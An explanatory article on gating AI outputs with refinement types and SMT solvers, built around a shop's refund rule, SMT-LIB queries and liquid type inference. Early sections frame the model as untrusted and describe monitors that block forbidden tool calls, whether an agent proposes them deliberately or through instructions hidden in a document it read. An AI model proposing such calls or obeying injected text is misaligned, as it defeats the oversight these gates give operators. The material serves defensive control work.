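# Checking AI outputs with refinement types and SMT solvers before they are released or acted on

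## What the check does and which question it answers

Refinement types and SMT solvers come from software verification, which tries to show that a program meets its specification. A refinement type is an ordinary data type, such as "whole number", plus a logical condition that each of its values must satisfy. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Programmers have long used the two together to find mistakes in their own code. They can also use both to check an AI model's output before anyone reads it or any machine carries it out.

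### The model proposes, the gate decides

A language model generates text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can produce a correct output one time and a wrong one the next. Much of that output never reaches a reader. For example, a model can emit a *tool call*, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or pays out a refund. A *gate* is a component that receives the model's output and lets it through, rejects it or sends it elsewhere, perhaps to a human reviewer. Once output passes the gate, *release* means showing or sending it to someone, and *actuation* means letting it change something, such as a database row or the position of a robot arm. The gate's *policy* is the written set of rules it enforces.

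The gates discussed here are deterministic software, so the same output checked against the same data always gets the same verdict. A second language model could judge the output instead, but it might score identical outputs differently between runs, and a model tends to score its own work too highly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends using a deterministic check wherever one exists and keeping the maker strictly separate from the checker.

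The gate's designer treats the model as an untrusted source. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, apply this to agents, which are models that choose and issue tool calls on their own. The agent proposes a call, and a separate monitor checks it before the tool runs. The monitor has to block a forbidden call whether the agent proposes it deliberately or because an attacker hid instructions in a document the agent read. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, go further. They represent the AI as a procedure with an empty body, whose return value can be any action of the right type, and they require the surrounding software to enforce its policy for every such action. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the model's training, prompt or strategy. They compare this approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever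 the reason for the failure.

This is attractive because nobody can currently prove much about what a large model will do, but people can prove things about small conventional programs. The approach still requires trust, but in the system around the model rather than in the model itself. In the setting of Shivakumar and colleagues, the application's developers must correctly describe what each tool does and where trustworthy data comes from, and every relevant action must pass through the monitor. If someone tampers with the address directory, the monitor can follow its rule perfectly and still let an email go to the wrong person. The *trusted parts* of a gate are everything that must be right for a passed check to be reliable: the rules, the input data, the enforcement code, and any translation from ordinary language into logic.

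### Types, predicates and the refund rule

A type describes a set of legal values. If a function expects a whole number, then 7 is legal and the word "seven" is not, and a compiler or a few lines of code can enforce this. But ordinary types are coarse. Jhala and Vazou (2020) point out in *Refinement Types* that a divisor can be a whole number and still be zero, and that a date can consist of three whole numbers and still name a day that its month doesn't have.

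A *predicate* is a condition on values that is either true or false, such as x ≥ 0. Attaching a predicate to a type gives a refinement type, usually written {x : B | p}, where B is the ordinary type and p is the predicate. *Refinement Types* (Park, 2026) defines the members of this type as exactly those values of B that make p true when substituted for x. So {x : int | x ≥ 0} contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not −1.

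Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. A customer paid 120 dollars for an order, and the shop has already refunded 40. The agent now issues a tool call containing one number, r, the refund in whole dollars. The shop gives r this type:

{r : int | 1 ≤ r ≤ paid − refunded}

For this order the upper limit is 120 − 40 = 80, so the type contains the whole numbers from 1 to 80. A proposal of 80 passes and one of 90 fails. The plain type "whole number" would accept both, as well as −500.

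The values of paid and refunded have to come from the shop's records. If the model could supply them along with r, it could raise its own limit. The limit also falls with each refund. Once the shop has paid out the 80 dollars, refunded is 120, the condition becomes 1 ≤ r ≤ 0, and no number satisfies it. The rule checks only the amount, so a refund of 80 dollars to a customer who was owed nothing still has the right type.

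The refund type is also a *dependent type*, a type that mentions a value, because it mentions the values paid and refunded. The textbook example is "a list of length n". Unrestricted dependent types can express any mathematical proposition, but Park explains that no procedure can then settle every check automatically, and programmers have to write proofs by hand. Refinement types also pair a type with a proposition, but they restrict the proposition to a logic simple enough for a solver to do the proofs.

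Tim Freeman and Frank Pfenning introduced the name "refinement types" in a 1991 paper on the programming language ML. According to Clancy's *Refinement Types, Annotated Bibliography*, their system let programmers divide a data type into finer subsets, so that the type checker would no longer warn about missing cases that could never arise. Jhala and Vazou trace the underlying idea to Robert Cartwright's 1976 work on LISP data types.

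### What a solver returns

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) compares an SMT solver to a much more powerful calculator and begins with a school algebra problem. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The user writes their current ages as a and b and enters a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, and the solver returns a = 18, b = 14. The "theories" in the name are the solver's built-in definitions of arithmetic, arrays, fixed-length machine numbers and the like, which make "+" mean addition rather than an arbitrary operation.

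A solver has three possible answers, and Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, fix their meaning for the whole field:

- *Satisfiable*: the solver has found an assignment of values that makes all the formulas true. It can usually print the assignment, as with the two ages.
- *Unsatisfiable*: the solver has established that no such assignment exists.
- *Unknown*: the search was inconclusive. The solver may have run out of time or memory, or, as cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains for one widely used solver, its method may be incomplete for that class of problem.

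"Unsatisfiable" is the powerful answer because it covers every assignment. One of the tutorial's worked examples is whether an even 32-bit number times another 32-bit number can equal 1 in machine arithmetic. None of the roughly nine quintillion pairs gives 1, and a solver can establish this by reasoning about the formulas, without trying each pair.

This gives a way to prove that a statement Y follows from assumptions X. One enters X together with the *negation* of Y. If the result is unsatisfiable, X cannot hold while Y is false, so Y follows. If the result is satisfiable, the returned assignment is a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which X holds and Y is false. A result of unknown does not show whether Y follows, and a cautiously designed gate will *fail closed*, which means it blocks the output whenever the check hits an error, times out or returns unknown.

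Whether a gate built on refinement types needs a solver depends on which of three questions someone is asking about the output. These questions are easy to confuse because the same rule appears in each.

### Does this value satisfy the rule?

The agent has proposed a refund of 90 dollars. Every quantity in the rule now has a definite value, so the gate substitutes the values and gets 1 ≤ 90 ≤ 80, which is false. A refund of 80 dollars would make the condition true. This is *evaluation*, and an ordinary "if" statement does it. A solver would return the same verdict, but it would have nothing to search for because every variable is fixed, and it would add another large piece of software to the trusted parts. Evaluation is also fast, taking about three microseconds per tool call in the *NOMOS* (2026) gate.

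Evaluation is enough for any finished output when all the relevant facts are available. A single tool call is the typical case. Other examples are a completed form, a record about to be written to a database, and a machine command with every number filled in. Evaluation is also enough for a sequence of actions that has already happened, since each step has definite values, but the gate must then keep some record of the earlier steps.

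Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification when they apply it to a running system. Leucker and Schallhart note in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (2008) that it works on black boxes, systems whose internals nobody has modeled, because the monitor checks only what the system does. It can therefore be applied to language models, which are black boxes in this sense.

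### Does the rule hold on every run?

Now suppose the shop asks the model for a program instead of a number. The program will run every night over all orders with an approved return, and the model writes a single line, r = paid − refunded, which pays out whatever is left. On the order above this gives 80, which passes, and the line would pass on thousands of other orders too. But if the shop has already refunded an order in full, paid − refunded is 0, which breaks the lower limit of the type.

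Successful trials can't rule out this kind of failure, however many there are, because the program will run on orders that don't exist yet. The shop wants to know that for every paid and refunded with 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, the program's r lies between 1 and paid − refunded. A formula like this, which must hold in every case for the program to have its declared type, is a *verification condition*. The next section explains how a checker derives it from the type and the program. A solver given the formula's negation returns a counterexample, such as paid = 120 and refunded = 120. If the model then adds a test so that the program pays only when refunded is less than paid, the negated formula becomes unsatisfiable, so the property holds for every possible order.

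This question arises whenever the output will have to handle inputs nobody has seen yet, as with a program, a spreadsheet formula, a plan with branches, or a controller for a machine. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, for example, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) require a generated program to pass a type checker before it may run. This question is harder than evaluation. Leucker and Schallhart point out that deciding whether all possible runs are legal often has higher computational complexity than deciding whether one recorded run is.

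The shop could avoid the harder question by checking each refund as the program produces it, which is sometimes the better design. But if the 301st refund of the night fails the check, the first 300 have already gone out, and the shop has to sort out a half-finished batch. A proof completed before the program runs prevents this problem.

### Does the claim follow when some facts are missing?

A customer asks the shop's chat assistant whether 50 dollars of the order can still be refunded, and the assistant drafts the answer "yes". The gate has the price, 120 dollars, but the refund records are temporarily unavailable, so it can assume only that refunded is between 0 and 120. The gate can't evaluate the rule because refunded has no specific value.

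A solver can still be useful if the gate's builder gives it the right query. In their tutorial, Barrett and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a statement is *possible* under the assumptions and checking whether it *must* be true, which is *entailment*. A refund of 50 dollars is possible, since the solver returns satisfiable, with refunded = 40 as one example. To check entailment, the gate enters the negation, that 50 is more than 120 − refunded, and the solver again returns satisfiable, for example with refunded = 100. The drafted "yes" is therefore consistent with everything on file but doesn't follow from it. The answer "you cannot get 130 dollars back on this order" does follow, because its negation would need 130 ≤ 120 − refunded, which is impossible when refunded is 0 or more. The solver returns unsatisfiable, so the gate can release that answer whatever the missing records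 contain.

The two queries are easy to confuse because "satisfiable" sounds like approval. A gate that released every claim the solver found possible would let through the "yes" about the 50 dollars, which is false if the shop has already refunded 100.

Some AI answers state in prose what a set of rules permits, such as whether an employee qualifies for leave or whether a policy covers a claim. Once the prose has been translated into formulas, the natural question for these answers is entailment. Entailment can also arise for a tool call, if a fact needed to apply the rule is unavailable when the call comes in.

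A solver handles proofs about all runs of a program and proofs of entailment in the same way. It receives assumptions and a negated conclusion, and the hoped-for answer is "unsatisfiable". The two cases differ in how a counterexample is used. When the output is a program, the counterexample is an input that breaks it, and the model can use it to repair the code. When the output is a claim, the counterexample is a situation that the available facts don't rule out, and the sensible response is often to find the missing fact. Once the refund records show 40 dollars, the question about the 50 dollars needs only evaluation, and the answer is yes. Even before the records arrive, a gate could try all 121 whole-dollar values of refunded in a loop instead of using a solver. That stops being practical when there are many unknowns or when they have no upper limit, as with the orders that the nightly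 program will process.

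## Turning a type into a question a solver can answer

A refinement type checker uses a fixed set of rules to turn the code a model writes for the shop into formulas a solver accepts. Wherever a value of one type has to serve as a value of another, the checker generates a logical implication. If all the implications hold, the program has its declared type.

Suppose the shop now wants a nightly program that lets customers ask for a particular amount. The program pays the smaller of that amount and what is left on the order, so r = min(requested, paid − refunded). As before, r must be a whole number from 1 to paid − refunded.

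### Subtyping as implication

One type is a *subtype* of another if every value of the first also belongs to the second. Positive whole numbers are a subtype of non-negative ones, for example, so a program may pass a positive number to any function that expects a non-negative one. For refinement types, *Lecture 23* (Park, 2026) gives the rule that {v : int | p} is a subtype of {v : int | q} exactly when p implies q for every value v. To compare positive with non-negative numbers, the checker tests whether v > 0 ⇒ v ≥ 0 always holds, where ⇒ means "implies".

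Usually the program supplies more facts than p alone. The checker keeps a *context*, a list of everything established so far about the variables in scope, and the implication becomes

context ∧ p ⇒ q

where ∧ means "and". Take the value paid − refunded. Nothing makes it positive in general, so {v | v = paid − refunded} is not a subtype of {v | 1 ≤ v}. Once the context contains refunded ≤ paid − 1, it is.

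The declared type of each input adds its predicate to the context. A definition such as left = paid − refunded adds an equation, which the checker gets from the types of the built-in operations. Jhala and Vazou make those types as exact as the logic allows, so the constant 3 has the type {v | v = 3}, and subtracting y from x gives {v | v = x − y}. For an "if", the checker adds the condition while it examines the "then" branch and the negated condition while it examines the "else" branch. Both branches must produce the type declared for the whole expression.

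### The refund program, step by step

The author first annotates the function with a type for each input and for the result:

```
refund(paid      : int,
       refunded  : {v : int | 0 ≤ v ≤ paid − 1},
       requested : {v : int | 1 ≤ v})
     : {v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ paid − refunded}

  left = paid − refunded
  if requested ≤ left then requested else left
```

The conditions on the inputs are *preconditions*, which the caller must meet. The condition on the result is a *postcondition*, which the function must meet whenever the preconditions hold. Here the precondition on `refunded` ensures that at least one dollar is left to refund.

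Next the checker generates two subtyping constraints, one for each way the function can finish. In the "then" branch the result equals requested, so {v | v = requested} must be a subtype of {v | 1 ≤ v ≤ paid − refunded}. In the "else" branch the result equals left, so {v | v = left} must be a subtype of the same type.

The checker then turns each constraint into an implication under the facts in scope. For the "then" branch it is

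0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid − 1 ∧ 1 ≤ requested ∧ left = paid − refunded ∧ requested ≤ left ∧ v = requested ⇒ 1 ≤ v ≤ paid − refunded

For the "else" branch, requested > left replaces requested ≤ left, and v = left replaces v = requested. The two implications together are the function's verification condition.

As with any proof of entailment, the last step is to negate: the checker gives the solver the left side of the implication together with the negated right side. In SMT-LIB, the input language that most solvers share, one query can cover both branches:

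```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const paid Int)
(declare-const refunded Int)
(declare-const requested Int)
(declare-const r Int)
(assert (<= 0 refunded (- paid 1)))
(assert (<= 1 requested))
(assert (= r (ite (<= requested (- paid refunded))
                  requested
                  (- paid refunded))))
(assert (not (<= 1 r (- paid refunded))))
(check-sat)
```

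Operators come before their arguments, so (- paid 1) means paid − 1, and "ite" is short for "if-then-else". The first line tells the solver to keep any assignment it finds, and QF_LIA names the logic, which is linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The first two assertions are the preconditions, the third is the program, and the last is the negated postcondition.

Together, the assertions describe a run in which the inputs are legal but the program computes an r outside its type. The solver returns "unsat", so no such run exists and the function is well typed. The case is small enough to confirm by hand. If r equals requested, it is at least 1 by the precondition and at most left by the branch condition. If r equals left, it is at the upper limit, and it is at least 1 because refunded is at most paid − 1.

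The checker must assume the branch condition when checking the "then" branch. Without this assumption, it would get a false counterexample, such as a request for 500 dollars with 80 left, even though the program would take the other branch in that case.

Now weaken the precondition on refunded to 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, so that the function must also handle orders that the shop has already refunded in full. Only the first assertion changes:

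```
(assert (<= 0 refunded paid))
```

This time the solver returns "sat", and (get-model) prints an assignment such as paid = 120, refunded = 120, requested = 50, r = 0. A fully refunded order breaks this program, just as it broke the one-line version. A solver may print other numbers, such as paid = refunded = 0, but every counterexample to this query has refunded equal to paid and r equal to 0. The function never returns more than what is left, so r can violate the type only by being too small, which happens only when nothing is left to refund.

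The counterexample doesn't show whether the code or its specification is wrong. The shop could restore the stronger precondition and make the calling code skip fully refunded orders. It could change the result type to allow 0, if a payment of zero is harmless. Or the model could add a branch that declines the request. Each change makes the query unsatisfiable again, but they are different policies, and the solver can't determine which is right.

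### Calls, arguments and results

When one function calls another, the checker uses only the called function's declared type and does not re-examine its body. It checks that each argument belongs to the declared input type, then adds the declared result type to the context, with the actual arguments filled in. This keeps the formulas small and lets people check large programs one function at a time, but the checker can't use any fact about the called function that its declared type leaves out.

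Suppose the refund program calls a library function min instead of using an "if", and the library declares the result of min(x, y) as {v | v ≤ x ∧ v ≤ y}. Every correct min satisfies this type, but the type is too weak because it also allows min(50, 80) to be −7. The solver would return r = −7 as a counterexample, and the checker would reject a correct program. If the declared type also requires the result to equal x or y, the program passes.

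Functions can also be values. Say the shop's own batch program is fixed, and the model supplies only the refund function that plugs into it. The batch program has a slot for that function, and the slot has a function type of its own. The model's function fits if its type is a subtype of the slot's type, which takes two checks:

- Every input that the slot may supply has to belong to the input type of the model's function.
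- Every result that the model's function may return, for those inputs, has to belong to the result type of the slot.

The slot must allow every result the function can return. The check on inputs runs in the opposite direction, so type theorists call it *contravariant*. The function must accept every input the slot can supply. If the slot supplies orders with refunded ≤ paid and the function accepts only orders with refunded ≤ paid − 1, the check fails at refunded = paid. The function may also accept inputs that the slot never supplies.

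Getting this direction wrong would make a gate unsafe. Suppose a refund function works only when refunded is 0, but the slot also supplies partly refunded orders. For an order with a positive price, v = 0 implies 0 ≤ v ≤ paid − 1, so a checker that compared inputs in the same direction as results would accept the function.

### How much a type may express

These steps work because every predicate in the example compares sums and differences, which a solver can handle. Full dependent types don't restrict predicates this way, so programmers have to write proofs by hand. Xi notes in *Dependent ML* that proof assistants such as Coq and NuPrl also need very verbose annotations to keep type checking decidable, and that the programming language has to exclude most side effects.

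Dependent ML, which Xi developed with Frank Pfenning, was an early compromise. It extends the programming language ML with types that mention values, but those values must come from a small, separate language of *indices* that contains no program code. A list's type includes its length as an index. For a function that appends lists of lengths m and n, the result type is a list of length m + n. To check the usual recursive definition, suppose the first list has an element followed by k others, so m = k + 1. The recursive call returns a list of length k + n, and putting the element back gives k + n + 1. The checker has to confirm that this equals m + n, which is simple arithmetic.

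Type checking in Dependent ML therefore reduces to solving constraints in the index language, and the difficulty depends on which index language the designer picks. Xi and Pfenning's prototype in *Dependent Types in Practical Programming* used linear inequalities over whole numbers, the same kind of constraint as in the refund program. Some results are hard to describe exactly. For example, when a function filters a list of length m, the length of the result depends on what the list contains, so Dependent ML uses a type that means "a list of some length n, where n is at most m".

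Liquid Haskell, a checker for Haskell, and F\*, a language built for verification, lie between Dependent ML and the proof assistants. In Liquid Haskell the predicates refer to ordinary program variables, so it needs no separate index language, but the predicates must stay within a logic the solver can decide. Jhala and Vazou show how such a system can also state propositions about user-defined functions, with the proofs written as ordinary programs. F\*, as Park describes it, sends the solver everything the solver can settle and uses full dependent types, with handwritten proofs, for the rest.

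The restricted end of this range is attractive for a gate because the model doesn't have to supply a proof. The refund rule fits there easily, but a rule such as "this sorting routine returns its input in a different order" takes more work to state, and some rules need a real proof.

### Finding the missing types

Writing annotations takes the most effort. In the benchmark programs for Dependent ML, type annotations made up 31% of the text. In *Liquid Types* (2008), Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala showed how a checker could fill in most of them ("liquid" is short for "logically qualified data"). The programmer or the tool supplies a finite set of candidate conditions. The checker names each missing predicate, generates constraints as before, and then looks for a combination of candidates that satisfies the constraints.

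Take the refund function with its original preconditions, but leave its result type blank and write κ(v) for the unknown predicate. Suppose also that the program passes the result to a function pay, which requires an amount of at least 1. There are now three constraints, and "facts" stands for the preconditions and the definition of left:

- facts ∧ requested ≤ left ∧ v = requested ⇒ κ(v)
- facts ∧ requested > left ∧ v = left ⇒ κ(v)
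- κ(r) ⇒ 1 ≤ r

These are *Horn constraints*, which are implications that may contain unknown predicates, with at most one unknown on the right. If κ were simply "true", the constraints for the two branches would hold but the one for pay would not. The algorithm therefore begins at the opposite extreme and sets κ to all the candidates at once. It then finds a constraint that fails, discards the candidates responsible, and repeats until every constraint with κ on the right holds. Here is what happens to five candidates, with a last column for the weaker precondition:

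| Candidate | "Then" branch | "Else" branch | "Else" branch if refunded ≤ paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ v | holds | holds | holds |
| 1 ≤ v | holds | holds | fails |
| v ≤ requested | holds | holds | holds |
| v ≤ paid − refunded | holds | holds | holds |
| v = requested | holds | fails | fails |

With the original precondition, only v = requested is removed. The remaining conditions include 1 ≤ v ≤ paid − refunded, which is the type the shop wanted. They also ensure that the program never pays more than the customer asked for. The constraint for pay then holds too.

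With the weaker precondition, 1 ≤ v also drops out and the constraint for pay fails. The checker can stop there because the process always finds the strongest combination of candidates that satisfies the branches. If that combination isn't strong enough for pay, no other combination that satisfies them will be. The process always terminates because there are finitely many candidates and each round discards at least one.

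Rondon and colleagues tested this on eleven of the Dependent ML benchmarks, using a fixed set of candidates to prove that every array access stays within bounds. Eight programs needed no manual hints and the other three needed one line each, so annotations fell from 31% of the text to under 1%. They also ran their tool on an open-source library for bit vectors and found a real bug. A copying function checked that the starting position plus the number of bits did not exceed the length. A request to copy zero bits from the very end passed this check, but the code still read a bit there and could crash. Ordinary tests easily miss boundary cases involving zero, such as this one and the fully refunded order.

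Inference has two weaknesses that matter for a gate. The more obvious one is that the checker can reject a correct program because a candidate condition is missing. *Local Refinement Typing* (Cosman and Jhala, 2017) gives a small example in which a program takes a non-negative number, subtracts 1 and adds 1 again. The result is non-negative, but proving it requires knowing that the intermediate value is at least −1, and the checker rejects the program unless someone supplies that condition as a candidate. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem in code without recursion by defining the unknown condition as the facts that lead to it. In this example, those facts are that the intermediate value is x − 1 for some x ≥ 0. Recursive code still needs candidates, but on an existing set of benchmarks the algorithm needed about half as many and ran nearly twice as fast.

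The other weakness can make a bad program pass. *Gradual Liquid Type Inference* (Vazou, Tanter and Van Horn, 2018) describes a function that divides by its argument in one branch and by 1 minus its argument in the other. If the checker has to infer the argument's type and no other code calls the function, it infers the predicate "false". No value satisfies "false", so the function has no legal inputs and can never divide by zero. It therefore passes, but the result is worthless. This happens because the checker treats the code it is given as the whole program.

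A model's output is often a function that nothing has called yet, so the gate's owner has to write the outermost type, with its preconditions, and leave only the types inside the function to inference. Jhala and Vazou likewise recommend that people write the types for an ordinary library's public functions and let the tool infer those for its internal ones.

### Reading the whole type as a formula

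So far every type has been a number with a condition attached. Tool calls and database records have more complicated types. A call might be either a refund with an amount or an email with an address. Most refinement checkers compare such types piece by piece, using rules for each kind of structure, and call the solver only for the predicates that remain.

In *Semantic Subtyping with an SMT Solver*, Bierman, Gordon and colleagues use the solver for the entire check of whether one type is a subtype of another. Their small data-processing language is based on M, a Microsoft modeling language. They translate each type T into a first-order formula that is true of x exactly when x belongs to T. The type "either a refund or an email" becomes a formula with "or" in it. A record type becomes the statement that x is a record with the named field and that the field's value has the right type. S is then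 a subtype of T if the context and the formula for S imply the formula for T.

This helps with code that inspects data before using it. Suppose a program tests whether a call's "kind" field equals "refund" and only then reads its "amount" field. The code is safe because an email never reaches the second step, but to verify this, a checker has to combine the test with the list of alternatives. A solver can do so with routine reasoning about "or" and equality, whereas the early release of M could not check an equivalent program ahead of time.

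The language also contains a *type test*, written "e in T", which takes a value and returns true or false. If T is a refinement type, the test checks that the value belongs to the underlying type and then evaluates the predicate. In the refund example, "90 in {r : int | 1 ≤ r ≤ 80}" returns false. A gate performs this evaluation on a single tool call, and the solver uses the same type for proofs about programs, so a shop can write its refund rule once and use it for both. To make this work, Bierman and colleagues require every predicate to finish and to give a single answer each time.

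Their checker also uses the type test to verify counterexamples. When a solver cannot decide a hard formula, it may still print a possible assignment, which may be wrong. Before showing the assignment to the user, the checker confirms that each variable's value belongs to the variable's declared type and that the offending value belongs to S but not to T. For the refund counterexample, this means evaluating a few comparisons with paid = refunded = 120 and r = 0. A gate that sends counterexamples back to a model for repair could do the same with very little computation.

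Their tool also uses the solver to check whether the context itself is satisfiable. If someone writes the preconditions refunded ≤ paid − 1 and refunded ≥ paid by mistake, no order meets both, so every program passes the check. The inferred "false" had the same effect, and one extra query detects the problem.

The prototype's speed suggests that the approach is practical. On about 130 test files, each check took from under one second to about three seconds on a laptop of the time, and the slowest file generated more than 300 proof obligations. The team had not yet tried it on large programs.

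### The reduction needs its own proof

A correct solver can still approve a bad program if the checker sends it the wrong question. Haskell provides a clear example. Most languages evaluate *eagerly*, computing each value as soon as the program defines it, while Haskell evaluates *lazily*, computing a value only when something needs it. Vazou, Seidel and colleagues set out to apply the standard rules to Haskell and presumed that the order of evaluation would make no difference, but they write in *Refinement Types For Haskell* that they "were wrong."

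Their example begins with a function called diverge, which does nothing but call itself forever. Its declared result type, {v : int | false}, contains no values, yet the checker accepts it. For a recursive function, the standard method assumes that the inner call has the declared type and then checks the body, which here is just that call. The declaration is in a sense correct, since a function that never returns can't return a value outside its type.

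Now a second function defines n as the result of diverge, defines y as 0, and divides x by y. Division requires a positive divisor. The context contains the predicate for n, which is "false", so the verification condition is

false ∧ y = 0 ∧ v = 0 ⇒ v > 0

A false assumption implies anything, so the solver correctly reports that the implication holds. In an eager language this is harmless, because the program gets stuck computing n and never reaches the division. Haskell is lazy and nothing needs n, so the program skips it and divides by zero. If the division were the shop's pay function and y were −500 instead of 0, the checker would approve a refund of minus 500 dollars.

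The error arises because a variable's predicate holds only if the variable gets a value, and the formulas leave out that condition. Under eager evaluation the condition is always met, so it doesn't need to be stated. Adding "n has a value" to the formulas would lead to a logic that current solvers don't handle efficiently. Vazou and colleagues instead have the type system label every variable whose computation might not finish, and the checker leaves those variables' predicates out of the context. In the example, this removes the "false", the formula becomes v = 0 ⇒ v > 0, and the solver rejects it.

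Dropping facts this way would also make the checker reject many good programs, so it tries to prove that functions finish. On more than 10,000 lines of widely used Haskell libraries, it proved that 96% of the recursive functions finish, with 1.7 lines of extra annotation per 100 lines of code.

For liquid types in an eager language, Rondon and colleagues prove that a program that passes their checker never gives a built-in operation an illegal input. They first prove this for an idealized system whose subtype comparisons no algorithm could always decide, then show that this system accepts every program their real checker accepts. Bierman and colleagues give their solver about 500 lines of axioms describing their data, and they used the proof assistant Coq to confirm that the axioms are true of the intended data model. These proofs don't automatically cover a checker adapted to a new language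 or a new translation from tool calls to formulas.

Even with a proved reduction, a result type covers only the runs that finish, so a nightly program that loops forever satisfies the refund type without paying any refunds. To rule this out, the checker must also prove that the program terminates.

The proofs also assume that built-in operations behave as their types describe. Jhala and Vazou point out that addition can violate this assumption, because adding 1 to the largest machine integer gives a smaller number. The subtraction in the refund program is safe because paid − refunded always lies between 1 and paid. A program that adds up the night's refunds is not protected from this error unless the declared type of addition includes the machine's limits.

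## Writing rules the solver can always decide

The refund program's verification condition contains only sums, differences and comparisons, and a solver can settle any formula of that kind. If the shop wants to refund a percentage of what is left, the formula multiplies two unknowns, the percentage and the remaining amount, and no procedure can settle every such formula over the whole numbers. A *decidable fragment* is a restricted logical language for which some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no. People who write policies determine whether the rules stay inside a decidable fragment, often without noticing.

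This matters only when the gate has to prove something. When it only evaluates a finished tool call, multiplying 25 by 80 is no harder than adding them.

### How the solver searches

An SMT solver works in two layers. The outer layer treats each basic statement, such as requested ≤ left, as a switch that is either true or false, and looks for a setting of the switches that satisfies the formula's "and", "or" and "not" structure. The inner layer consists of *theory procedures*, one for arithmetic, one for arrays and so on, which reject settings whose values contradict each other. When a theory procedure rejects a setting, it returns the conflicting statements, and the solver records that combination so that it doesn't try it again. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, describes this two-layer design as the default engine of Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft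 Research.

The refund query is a small example, in which left stands for paid − refunded. The preconditions give left ≥ 1 and requested ≥ 1. The program adds two cases: either requested ≤ left and r = requested, or requested > left and r = left. The negated result type adds the condition r < 1 or r > left.

1. The solver tries requested ≤ left. The program then forces r = requested.
2. It tries r < 1. The arithmetic procedure finds a conflict, because r equals requested and requested is at least 1. The solver records that r = requested excludes r < 1.
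3. The negated type now forces r > left. This conflicts too, because r equals requested and requested ≤ left.
4. Both conflicts go back to the choice in step 1, so the solver reverses it. Now requested > left, and the program forces r = left.
5. With r = left, the option r < 1 conflicts with left ≥ 1, and the option r > left conflicts with r = left. No choice remains to reverse, so the answer is "unsatisfiable".

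Five steps cover infinitely many orders. If some complete setting had passed the arithmetic check, the solver would have answered "satisfiable", and the arithmetic procedure would have supplied the numbers for a counterexample.

A formula can also mix theories. Suppose a formula says that order numbers a and b satisfy a ≤ b and b ≤ a, and that customer(a) differs from customer(b). Neither the arithmetic procedure nor the procedure for functions can find a conflict alone. But the arithmetic procedure can derive a = b and pass it to the function procedure. That procedure then derives customer(a) = customer(b), which contradicts the formula. Bjørner and Nachmanson, in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, identify the Nelson-Oppen framework as the contract for such exchanges between theories whose own symbols don't overlap.

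### What each fragment can express

The table lists the main kinds of rule. The first six rows use no *quantifiers*, which are phrases such as "for every" or "there exists". *NP-complete* means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

| Kind of rule | Decidable? | Worst-case cost | Example for an AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, real numbers | Yes | NP-complete; polynomial if only "and" joins the conditions | The shares in a proposed portfolio add up to 1 |
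| Linear arithmetic, whole numbers | Yes | NP-complete | 1 ≤ r ≤ paid − refunded |
| Equality with uninterpreted functions | Yes | NP-complete; polynomial if only "and" joins the conditions | Nobody approves their own expenses |
| Arrays | Yes | NP-complete | The update changes one balance and no other |
| Bit-vectors of fixed width | Yes | NP-complete | The sum fits in 32 bits |
| Datatypes | Yes | NP-complete | The call is a refund or an email, and only a refund has an amount |
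| Linear arithmetic with quantifiers | Yes | At least doubly exponential for whole numbers | Some delivery slot works for every possible delay up to 30 minutes |
| Quantifiers over names and relations, without functions | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete, provably harder than NP-complete | No agent approves a payment it created |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, real numbers | Yes | Doubly exponential with the usual method | Stopping distance grows with the square of speed |
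| Nonlinear arithmetic, whole numbers | No | No limit | The total is price × quantity, with both unknown |
| Unrestricted quantifiers | No | No limit | Every employee has a supervisor, alongside arbitrary other rules |
| Recursive functions | No | No limit | The night's refunds add up to the ledger total |
| Strings with lengths, replacement and conversion to numbers | Not in general | No limit | The number inside the message text matches the order |

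A *linear* formula may multiply an unknown by a constant but not by another unknown. That is enough for budgets, quotas, stock levels and dates written as day counts. The choice between real and whole numbers can change the answer, since 2x = 1 has a solution only among the reals. A proof about real numbers may also fail to hold for the machine's arithmetic. *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) notes that Liquid Haskell represents the machine's decimal type, Double, as exact real numbers. When a machine adds 0.1 and 0.2 as Doubles, the result is not exactly 0.3, so a gate for payments should count whole cents.

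The only rule the solver has for an *uninterpreted function* is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Suppose a model drafts a list of who approves whose expenses, and under it Ann is both her approver's approver and her approver's approver's approver. Since Ann's approver's approver is Ann, that person's approver is Ann's approver. The list also says that person's approver is Ann, so Ann approves her own expenses. Solvers find such chains by merging terms that must be equal until no new equalities follow, without needing a definition of "approver".

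Arrays represent tables that a program reads and writes. A rule that the new table equals the old one with entry 7 replaced by 40 also requires every other entry to stay the same, which a gate often needs to check for a database update. Domínguez and Spiwack (2025), in *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, used arrays to give Liquid Haskell a theory of finite maps, which are tables where some keys have no entry. Each array cell holds a value or "none". Insertion and lookup translated directly, but comparing whole maps needed an operation that Z3 has and some other solvers lack.

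Bit-vectors model the fixed-length numbers inside a computer, so they capture overflow. Z3 turns each operation into a circuit of true/false variables. In an addition, for example, the lowest bit of the sum is 1 when exactly one of the two lowest input bits is 1, and a 1 carries to the next bit when both are. Bjørner and colleagues report that this approach has worked well on 32-bit arithmetic but works less well with quantifiers and with the 256-bit numbers of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

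Datatypes describe structured values. The solver knows that a refund is never an email and that two refunds with the same fields are equal.

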